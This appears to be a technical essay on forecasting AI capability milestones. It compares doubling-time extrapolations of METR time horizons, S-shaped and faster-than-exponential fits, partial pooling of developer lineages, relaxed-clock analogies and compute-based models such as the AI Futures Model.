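The latest starting point is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3, 2026 (Latent.Space, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If H₀ is 40 hours, the 167-hour target is log₂(167/40) = 2.06 doublings away.

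- At 196 days per doubling, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, that takes 404 days and gives mid-October 2027.
- At 3.6 months per doubling, the figure from Kinniment and colleagues, it takes 7.4 months and gives mid-April 2027.

An older starting point provides a rough check. Lee's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours in February 2026, is 3.8 doublings short of the target. Starting there, the recent doubling time gives late March 2027, three weeks from the date based on Astra. The slower doubling time gives February 2028, so the forecast based on it has moved four months earlier in seven months. The recent rate fits 2026 better, partly because METR estimated it from 2026 models.

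Both dates apply to public models, 50% success and tasks that resemble METR's. At 80% success, a horizon five times shorter would add 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the recent rate. The date is later still for work like OpenAI's own research tasks, because the starting horizon is 18 times shorter and the doubling time is longer. The 50% horizon on those tasks was about 133 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every five months. A month-long task is therefore 6.2 doublings away, and the same formula gives May 2029.

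### Which error matters most

If n is the number of doublings to the target and the errors are independent, they combine roughly as follows:

(error in T)² ≈ (n × error in D)² + (D × error in n)²

An error in the starting level shifts the estimated date by the same amount however far away the target is, but an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling, so it shifts the date more when the target is further away.

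Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months with a standard deviation of 0.8 months, which puts METR's figures of 89 and 131 days within one standard deviation. Suppose also that Astra's score is as uncertain as that of Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval spans 3.7 doublings. The standard deviation of Astra's score is then about 0.95 doublings, or 3.4 months.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 196 days | Error from H₀ | Error from D | Combined error |
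|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | October 2027 | 3.4 months | 1.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | September 2029 | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | May 2029 | June 2031 | 3.4 months | 7.2 months | 7.9 months |

For the one-month task, uncertainty about the starting level affects the estimated date more than uncertainty about the doubling time does. The doubling time matters more for targets beyond 4.3 doublings, which is about five months of work. Forecasts for near targets therefore improve most with a better measurement of today's models, and forecasts for distant ones with a better estimate of the rate.

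The errors in H₀ and the slope are rarely independent when both come from the same fit. If the newest model's score is too high, it raises H₀ and steepens the line, and both errors make the estimated date too early. The real error is then larger than the formula gives.

An error in H* acts like an error in H₀. H* has no error if the target is a stated task length, but it has a large one if the forecaster has to guess what length corresponds to a milestone such as "can replace a company's programmers".

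### Choosing the period

For the longer targets, the two date columns in the table differ by more than their combined errors because the error bars don't include uncertainty from the choice of years to fit. A single model can also change the result substantially. For METR's scores on Time Horizon 1.1, a least-squares line through GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 137 days, but leaving out GPT-4 shortens it to 90 days.

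| Fit | Doubling time | Date for Opus 4.6's level (14.5 hours) | Date for 40 hours | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 137 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 | 90 days | February 2026 | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| Actual release | | February 2026 | September 2026 | |

The shorter period's prediction for Opus 4.6 was almost exactly right. For Astra's 40 hours, its prediction was two months too early, while the longer period's was nearly five months too late. That comparison is only approximate because it spans two sets of tasks. The shorter fit still did better both times, but it uses only five models, and GPT-4o's low score largely determines its slope.

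#### A forecast from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues faced the same choice with their combined scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the paper's original units, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that line by three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028.

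To express scores as task lengths, they fitted a line to models that also had METR scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles every 4.1 months. The paper's main text rounds this up to "around 5 months", while a footnote gives about four. Under the same formula, a month-long task corresponds to a score of 3.74. Counting from GPT-5's release, models that gain 0.55 units a year would reach that score in late July 2027, between the two dates calculated from Astra. The interval for the rate alone puts the date between March 2027 and January 2028.

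Ho and colleagues translate their 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are weeks of 168 hours, so the forecast is much closer to a year of human work than to four months. A score of 4.4, for example, corresponds to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours but 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the capabilities of the following year's models. They deliberately chose the most unfavourable cut-off, just before the first reasoning models appeared, so the test shows how a trend fails when methods change rather than how it usually performs.

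With one bend allowed, the fitted line steepened in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, and the doubling time fell from 6.4 to 3.3 months. Extending the earlier slope for a year after the bend would have given an estimate 0.34 units, or 1.8 doublings, too low.

A forecaster who spots such a bend early can switch to the new rate. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. A bend found this way is a reason to calculate a second date using the new rate, while still giving the older rate some weight until several more models confirm the change.

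### Whether the curve flattens

A straight line in doublings is an exponential in hours, and nothing grows exponentially forever. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well. Their preprint, dated February 9, 2026, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's 15 frontier models:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The curve starts out almost exponential. At its inflection point, the horizon is half the ceiling and is growing fastest in hours, but its doubling rate has already fallen to half its early value. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

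The curve fits the data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error for GPT-5 counts far more than a tenfold error for GPT-2. METR fits logarithms, so the same percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two curves by their errors in minutes is unfair.

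One of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They also tried a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's curve as a special case, but they fitted it differently, and its mean squared error was more than eight times that of METR's curve.

#### Two waves of progress

Unlike the first, their second model offers a reason for the plateau. It treats the time horizon as the product of two factors, the quality of the base model and the gain from reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. Base models improved quickly and then slowed, and reasoning became the main source of progress. Ge and colleagues date the two inflection points to November 21, 2024 and June 6, 2026. In this model, progress levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

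In a simplified model with k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, capability provably grows like e^(kx) before any technology matures, where x is time. Each technology that matures lowers the growth rate, and capability levels off after the last one. With three technologies, the growth rate falls in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. A long, nearly exponential record can therefore come from a series of separate advances, and the growth continues only if new ones keep arriving.

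In the simplified version, the growth rate can only fall, but METR's doubling time shortened after reasoning models appeared. The fitted model can reproduce this speedup because it adds the reasoning factor only for reasoning models. Another breakthrough could speed up progress again, and the model cannot predict when one will come.

#### What happened in 2026

The single S-shaped curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours, because its value in June 2025 must have been between the original scores of o3 (94 minutes, April) and GPT-5 (138 minutes, August). METR had already posted a score of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, near the top of that range, but the preprint's data stop one model earlier. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6. Its corrected estimate is 12 hours, far above the ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval is about five hours.

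The two-factor model should be tested on later data, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then levels off. Each of the two factors can at most double after its inflection point, so the ceiling must be less than four times the June 2026 level. METR's seven-month trend takes GPT-5's 138 minutes to about six hours by June 2026, so the ceiling is below 25 hours. Astra came out in September at about 40 hours, and Faisal reports that METR found the exponential trend unbroken in November.

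Astra's score is uncertain and comes from a newer set of tasks, so it can't rule out every version of the model. But progress did not plateau when the model predicted, and it was faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic. They had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and had asked for this kind of comparison with new data.

METR objects to S-shaped fits on more general grounds. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, when an exponential has reached two hours, a similar S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours would be within a tenth of a percent of two hours, and one with a ceiling of 20 hours would be at 1.8 hours. A hundredfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the measurement by only 9%, and METR's margins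 of error are many times larger than that.

An exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did, but a good fit to past data can't show when growth will slow. A forecaster who expects a ceiling needs evidence from outside the trend, such as a limit on computing power or money.

### Whether the curve steepens

The best-known forecast with a faster-than-exponential curve is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies for every research engineer.

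The first of their two methods is the trend formula with a range for every input:

- H₀ is 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- D is 4.5 months in March 2025, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They chose it by weighing METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark.
- H* is 10 years for Lifland and six weeks for Jurkovic.
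- Making the system fast and cheap enough adds about four months.
- A further adjustment of 1.2 months allows for companies having better models than the public does.

They also let AI speed up its own development before the milestone arrives.

Lifland's 80% range for H* runs from one month to 1,200 years, or almost 14 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, uncertainty about the target alone spreads the estimated date over more than five years.

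The main departure from METR's method is in the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. With the shrinking doublings, the time needed for n of them is:

time = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The next table applies the three shapes to the central values, leaving out the other adjustments and counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

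| Shape | 10-year target (16.3 doublings) | Six-week target (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Steady doublings | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | March 2039 | February 2031 |

For the distant target, the choice of the trend's shape moves the date by up to 11 years, far more than the likely error in today's time horizon would. The full simulation gave a median of 2027 for both forecasters.

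The second method starts with RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, and found that AI would reach the level of the best human, about 1.5, in 2026. An S-shaped curve makes more sense here than for time horizons because the tasks limit how high the score can go. Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year.

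They then estimated how long each remaining obstacle would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's central estimates include 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without supplied tests, and three for large codebases. His seven estimates total 42.5 months before accounting for any speed-up from AI. The largest again comes from the time horizon and its doubling time, so the two methods are not independent. Lifland's median with this method was 2028.

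#### The argument over the curve

A physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. Titotal's main objection was that about a dozen data points can't support such a specific curve, and that quite different curves fit them about as well. Titotal also pointed out that the model's shrinking doubling times lead to an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. The formula's limit is 10D, or 45 months, so that date is December 2028 whatever the starting level. If AI in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, the 10-year target would have come five months later than it does when starting from 15-minute tasks.

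Extending the curves backwards supports the first objection. Going by 50% horizons, GPT-2 was about 10.7 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The shrinking-doublings curve reaches GPT-2's level in April 2017, 22 months before GPT-2 came out. Steady doublings of 4.5 months reach it in February 2021, two years after. A curve whose doublings shrink by 6.3% each time passes through both models, but it reaches infinity in early 2031 instead of December 2028. The historical record isn't enough to distinguish 6.3% from 10% if the pace also varied for other reasons, and the choice between them changes the date by more than two years.

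Lifland had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback, which moved his median from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. In reply to titotal, he accepted several corrections to the model and its presentation but defended the faster-than-exponential shape. An AI system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible, the time horizon can't reach that point by doubling at a steady rate all the way.

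Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, though they are unsure whether this holds for AI. These are reasons to give a steepening curve some probability, but they provide little evidence about when it steepens or by how much, and the date depends on both. The AI Futures Project's later models estimate the speed-up from AI research more directly.

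Measurements since then have not settled the question. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the three most relevant curves give these values:

| Curve | September 2026 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 4.5 months | 17 hours | 110 hours |
| Steady, 3.5 months | 37 hours | 400 hours |
| Starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 10% each time | 31 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Measured (GPT-6 Astra) | about 40 hours | |

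Astra's score counts against a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, but it fits the other two curves about equally well. By September 2027 those two curves will differ by almost a factor of four. METR could tell them apart then, if it has enough tasks that take people several months.

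## Giving each lineage its own rate

A line through the best models gives a single rate, which suits the question of when any system will first do something. Many forecasts instead concern one lineage, such as a particular developer's models. Using one rate for every lineage ignores real differences between them, but a separate rate for a lineage with only two measured models is mostly noise. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates a rate for each lineage but pulls the poorly measured rates toward the group average.

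### How partial pooling works

Suppose the true rates of different lineages vary around a mean m with variance v (the square of the standard deviation). The forecaster observes a rate x for one lineage, with error variance e. The best estimate of its true rate is:

estimated rate = (x/e + m/v) / (1/e + 1/v)

This is a weighted average in which the lineage's own rate has weight v/(v + e), so every lineage gets the same rate if v is zero and keeps its own if v is very large.

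The error variance depends on how many scores the lineage has and how far apart they are:

e = s² / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the standard deviation of a score in doublings, t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average of those dates.

In an invented example, lineages P and Q each have five measured models, released six months apart, and R has only two, also six months apart. If s is half a doubling, roughly the uncertainty in METR's score for GPT-5, then e is 0.1 for P and Q but 2 for R. The observed rates are two doublings a year for P, three for Q and five for R.

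The forecaster can estimate v from the two well-measured lineages. Their rates have a variance of 0.5, of which measurement error explains 0.1, leaving 0.4 for v. Weighting each of the three rates by 1/(v + e) gives an m of 2.74 doublings a year. If the forecaster assumed a single rate for all lineages, the weights would be 1/e and the estimate would be 2.56.

Suppose all three lineages have a time horizon of 8 hours on December 1, 2026, and the milestone is 128 hours, four doublings away.

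| Lineage | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate | Date with one rate | Date with separate rates | Date with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (5 models) | 2.0 | 2.1 | late June 2028 | December 2028 | mid-October 2028 |
| Q (5 models) | 3.0 | 2.9 | late June 2028 | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| R (2 models) | 5.0 | 3.1 | late June 2028 | mid-September 2027 | mid-March 2028 |

For P and Q, partial pooling puts 80% of the weight on the lineage's own rate, so their dates hardly change. For R, it puts only 17% there, and the date moves six months later. This matters most when predicting which lineage will reach the milestone first. Separate rates put R first by more than six months, while partial pooling puts R and Q less than a month apart, which is practically a tie. The lineage with the highest observed rate is often the one with the noisiest measurements, so picking the fastest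 from a list of separate rates tends to give a date that is too early.

Three lineages are too few to estimate v precisely. If v were 0.1, R's date would be mid-May 2028, and if v were 2, it would be around the start of December 2027. A third model from R, six months after the second, would help by cutting e to 0.5 and raising the weight on R's own rate from 17% to 44%.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster has no prior reason to expect R to differ from the other lineages. If R consists of reasoning models and the others don't, the forecaster shouldn't pull R's rate toward the group average. The forecaster should instead pool R with other reasoning models, or use R's own rate with a wide range.

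#### Separate and shared rates in AI research

Ho and colleagues had to choose between shared and separate rates when they estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Their estimate depended on how much capability rises with training compute, and they had enough data to measure this for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Averaging the three slopes gave a sixfold reduction in compute per year, while using each family's slope separately gave fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold reductions. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 family, which produced the twentyfold figure, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Partial pooling would have reduced that family's influence without removing it, if its slope was measured less precisely than the others.

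*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses partial pooling to estimate the success rates of AI agents, though not dates. When the researchers hid results from the model and then predicted them, the predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in average success between tasks.

### Relaxed clocks

Partial pooling takes the dates of past models as known and estimates the rates. Evolutionary biologists often have to estimate both at once. They compare the DNA of living species and count the differences, which gives each branch of the tree a length:

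branch length = rate of change × time

The number of DNA changes on a branch depends on both the rate of change and the time elapsed. A branch with 20 changes could have gained two per million years for 10 million years, or four per million years for 5 million years. The original molecular clock resolved this ambiguity by assuming one rate for the whole tree, but Schwartz and Mueller (2010) note in *Branch length estimation and divergence dating* that later research found this assumption fails for distantly related species. A relaxed clock lets the rate vary from branch to branch, within limits.

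One way to set the limits is to assume that every branch's rate comes from a common distribution. The software estimates the distribution's average and spread together with the dates, so it is in effect partial pooling with unknown dates. Another way, called penalised likelihood, looks for the rates and dates that maximise:

fit to the DNA data − λ × (sum of squared changes in rate between neighbouring branches)

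A large λ forces the rates to be nearly equal, as in the original clock, while a small λ lets each branch have almost any rate.

Both methods need dated fossils to separate rate from time. A fossil is always younger than the split that produced its group, so it sets a minimum age for that split. DateLife, software by Sánchez Reyes and colleagues, offers both methods for trees that have branch lengths. It uses even spacing by default only when a tree has no branch lengths.

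#### What smoothing does to an abrupt change

In the earlier two-year example, the time horizon doubles twice in the first year and four times in the second. The second doubling happens at month 12, but even spacing puts it at month 8. Suppose the forecaster also knows that the pace before the first anchor was two doublings a year. Minimising the squared changes in rate, with the distances treated as exact, moves the estimate only to month 8.8.

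The penalty is smaller for two small changes than for one large one, so the estimated rate rises to 2.7 doublings a year after the first anchor and to 3.2 after the undated milestone, instead of staying at two and then jumping to four. This removes only a fifth of the error. Smoothing works when the pace changes gradually, but an abrupt change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, requires another dated model near it.

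#### When the distances are wrong

A relaxed clock also depends on accurate branch lengths. When DNA changes several times at the same place, later changes hide earlier ones, so long branches look too short. Schwartz and Mueller measured this effect by simulating trees with known branch lengths. A common Bayesian program underestimated the longest branches by a median of about 30% with 1,000 DNA positions and 15% with 10,000. If the dated fossils lie on such a branch, the estimated rate is too low, and more recent splits look older than they are.

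A test that compresses large differences in AI capability would have the same effect. Suppose six doublings take two years, but the test registers only 4.2. The forecaster calculates 5.7 months per doubling instead of four. If a milestone came two doublings before the last anchor, the forecaster then dates it more than 11 months before that anchor instead of eight.

### Where AI lineages differ from species

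Distance on an AI capability scale corresponds to branch length in a relaxed clock. A tested public model is like a fossil because it shows that a capability existed by the model's release date, but not when the capability first appeared.

Most relaxed clocks assume that two branches evolve independently after they split. But AI developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and adopt methods that work elsewhere, so their rates move together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning at several leading companies.

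Developers that are behind also tend to gain more. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied ratings from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They compared each new model's improvement in categories such as coding and creative writing with the developer's previous gap behind the best rival. After they adjusted for developer, category and date, a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

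Raman and colleagues concluded that lucky and unlucky scores alone probably don't explain this pattern. The result shows that lagging developers catch up, but it doesn't prove that they copy the leaders, because they could also close gaps independently if early improvements in a category are easier than later ones. In either case, a lagging developer's extra speed should fade as the gap closes.

Shared changes also make the average rate less certain. If N lineages have rates with variance v and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is:

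v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a v of 0.4, ten independent lineages would give an average with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings a year. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.47, and no number of extra lineages could bring it below 0.45. A forecaster can allow for this by splitting each rate into two parts:

lineage's rate in a period = shared rate in that period + lineage's own deviation

Partial pooling then applies to the lineages' deviations from the shared rate. That rate needs its own range, because a new method could change every lineage's pace at once.

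A developer's deviation may not last either. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures whether a laboratory's models are relatively better at reasoning or at coding. Google's models consistently favor reasoning. Over four releases, DeepSeek's went from favoring reasoning by 11.2 points (V2.5) to favoring coding by 4.7 points (V3.2). A forecaster who extended DeepSeek's early rates would have missed this reversal. Raman and colleagues found some lasting strengths and weaknesses, but only 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

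No published AI timeline appears to use a full relaxed clock, or even partially pooled rates for each lineage. Partial pooling toward a shared rate is the more useful part to borrow, because the release dates of public models are already known. The full method would be most useful for unreleased models, whose dates and capabilities are both uncertain, but outsiders have few measurements of these models.

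### Estimating the score of an untested model

Lineages often have few measured models because METR skips some releases and tests others late. If an untested model has an ECI score, the forecaster can convert it to a time horizon with the rule of about five points per doubling, which Naam reports for 80% success:

estimated horizon = known horizon × 2^((new ECI − known ECI) / 5)

METR's chart lacked GPT-5.5 in May 2026, but a forecaster can estimate the Pro version's 80% horizon from its ECI. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI of 161.7, compared with 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The table in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex as 55 minutes. The difference of 5.5 points is 1.1 doublings, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro is just under two hours. Its ECI interval of 159 to 164.9 gives a range of 80 minutes to three hours, and errors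 in the older model's scores and in the rule itself would widen that range.

The rule fits the long record well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex, the ECI rose by 30 points and the 80% horizon doubled 5.9 times, or once every 5.1 points. But the rule applies only to Epoch AI's index. Donahue used a similar index built from companies' self-reported results. On that index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 are 47 points apart, and their 50% horizons differ by 5.1 doublings, or about nine points per doubling.

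#### How conversions have fared

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons for three new models, according to Aigazine. Two months later, a forecaster on an online forum tried to predict METR's results for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares Epoch AI's predictions and the forecaster's first personal guesses with METR's measurements, as Donahue lists them.

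| Model | Source of estimate | Estimated 50% horizon | METR's measurement | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 0.4 too high |
| GPT-5.2 | Epoch AI | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 0.7 too low |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Epoch AI | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 0.9 too low |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Forum guess | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | 0.5 too high |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Forum guess | 8.7 hours | 12 hours | 0.5 too low |

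The average error is 0.6 doublings, or 11 weeks at 131 days per doubling. Estimates with this error are accurate enough to fill a gap in a long record, but not to rank models released in the same season. For example, Epoch AI's conversion ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of its three models, while METR's measurement ranked it last. Uncertainty in METR's measurements explains part of the error, since four of the five estimates lie within METR's 95% intervals and the one for Opus 4.5 falls just outside.

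The forum estimate was also unstable. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI, recalculated the scores and fitted a line through eight models that METR had measured. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, largely because of its result on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks, and adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, look harder. Anthropic had published an ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.6 but none for SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI had done the reverse for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.3 Codex therefore moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model's results had changed. METR later measured a horizon twice as long for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5.3 Codex.

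A close fit to past data doesn't prevent this. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line that explains more than 99% of the variation in 50% horizons and estimates 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later recalculated its index with fewer tests, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* lowers the Mythos Preview estimate to 33.8 hours. Donahue's conversion gave about 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

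METR's test can't settle which conversion was best. The two methods originally predicted 5.5 and 2.7 hours at 80% success for the version that Anthropic launched in April. METR measured 3.1 hours, but on an earlier version. If the launched version was more capable, Donahue's estimate of 2.7 hours was too low, but 5.5 hours could still be right.

#### Allowing for the developer

Some conversion errors follow the developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. METR's tasks are mostly software, so one conversion for every developer may underrate Claude models and overrate Gemini models, as Epoch AI's did. A forecaster can add a correction u for each developer:

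log₂(horizon) = a + b × ECI + u

Here too, estimates for developers with few measured models need partial pooling, which pulls each u toward zero. The correction applies to only one conversion. In the forum forecaster's fit, Anthropic's models performed slightly worse than predicted.

Any other measure of task length needs its own conversion before it can substitute for METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 131 days, but its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 37.7 hours, three times METR's, and its horizon for o1-preview is 18 times METR's. Dividing every WeirdML horizon by the same number would therefore place some models more than a doubling too high or too low.

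Converted scores need a larger s than measured ones when they go into a lineage's trend. They also make lineages look more alike, because they all come from the same conversion line. The forecaster should therefore estimate v, the variance between lineages, from measured scores only.

### Forecasts by model family

Some published methods give each model family its own parameters, but they predict benchmark scores instead of dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) discusses two. Observational Scaling Laws derives a general capability score from a model's results on several benchmarks. Sloth estimates how efficiently each family turns training compute into capability. Both need results from a new family before they can predict its other scores. A line fitted to one existing family also misses algorithmic improvements in the next family,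 so it tends to underestimate future models.

Pimpale and colleagues therefore fitted one line to the frontier. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the LM Arena ratings of the best models by release date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score, using all available models.

They backtested this on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting to earlier models and predicting later ones. The typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted benchmark scores directly from dates. Replacing the ratings with a summary of benchmark results reduced the error to 8.2 points, but fewer frontier models had the necessary scores. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is little evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

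Pimpale and colleagues' February 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, can now be checked. They expected the best agents to score 87% by January 2026, but the highest score by then in Donahue's table is 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. They also expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview, which was restricted to a few partners, scored 93.9% when Anthropic announced it on April 7, about a month after the central date. The first public model above 90% came later still. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too slow because it left out the new reasoning methods, but on this benchmark it was slightly too fast.

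A single frontier line did well here because the question was when any system would reach the score. It can't be used to predict which developer will get there, or when a particular follower will. For a lineage with no measured models, partial pooling uses the group's mean rate as the estimate and the full variance between lineages as its uncertainty. In the example with P, Q and R, a new developer starting at 8 hours would reach 128 hours in about 17 months, with a two-in-three chance of taking between 14 and 23 months if m and v are right.

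## Estimating dates from compute, coding speed-up and revenue

Test scores become less useful for measuring the distance to a milestone as models outgrow the tests. Some milestones also have no agreed score on any test. One is the Automated Coder (AC), the AI Futures Project's name for an AI system that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, cut his estimate of it from three years to one in April 2026. If time horizons double every 131 days, that change alone moves the date seven months earlier.

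The time horizon also varies with the type of coding. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and two or three times lower on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. One model's horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two types of task, which is more than five doublings.

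### Compute as a measure of distance

An older approach estimates how much computation it would take to train the AI system in question, then calculates when developers will have that much:

date = today + log(compute needed ÷ compute used today) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

The growth factor has two parts because developers both buy more compute and find algorithms that need less of it. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined growth is twelvefold a year. A system that needs 1,000 times today's compute is then 2.8 years away, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 11 months.

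Early forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and gave a median date of 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040. Tom Davidson then added the effect of AI automating its own development, and also got 2040. Compute and efficiency have since grown faster than Davidson expected, and correcting those inputs moves his model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

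### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that estimates the requirement from AI systems instead of brains. It measures distance in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. For example, if new methods get the same result as older ones with a third of the compute, a model trained with them has three times the effective compute of one trained with the old methods on the same hardware.

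Effective compute still depends on test scores, because measuring it requires a definition of "the same result". The August 2026 version of the model uses the ECI for this, and treats it as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. The ECI starts at 161 and currently rises by 15 points a year.

The model simulates how fast effective compute will grow as companies buy hardware, hire researchers and hand more of the research to AI. The AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount. The December version set that amount from time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives:

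- **Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses the AC's time horizon, and the model extends the trend of time horizon against effective compute until it reaches that level.
- **Coding uplift.** This is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The forecaster estimates today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model then works out how capable AI must become before it can do all the coding without people.
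- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading AI developer will have when the AC arrives. The model extends the trend of revenue against ECI to that amount.

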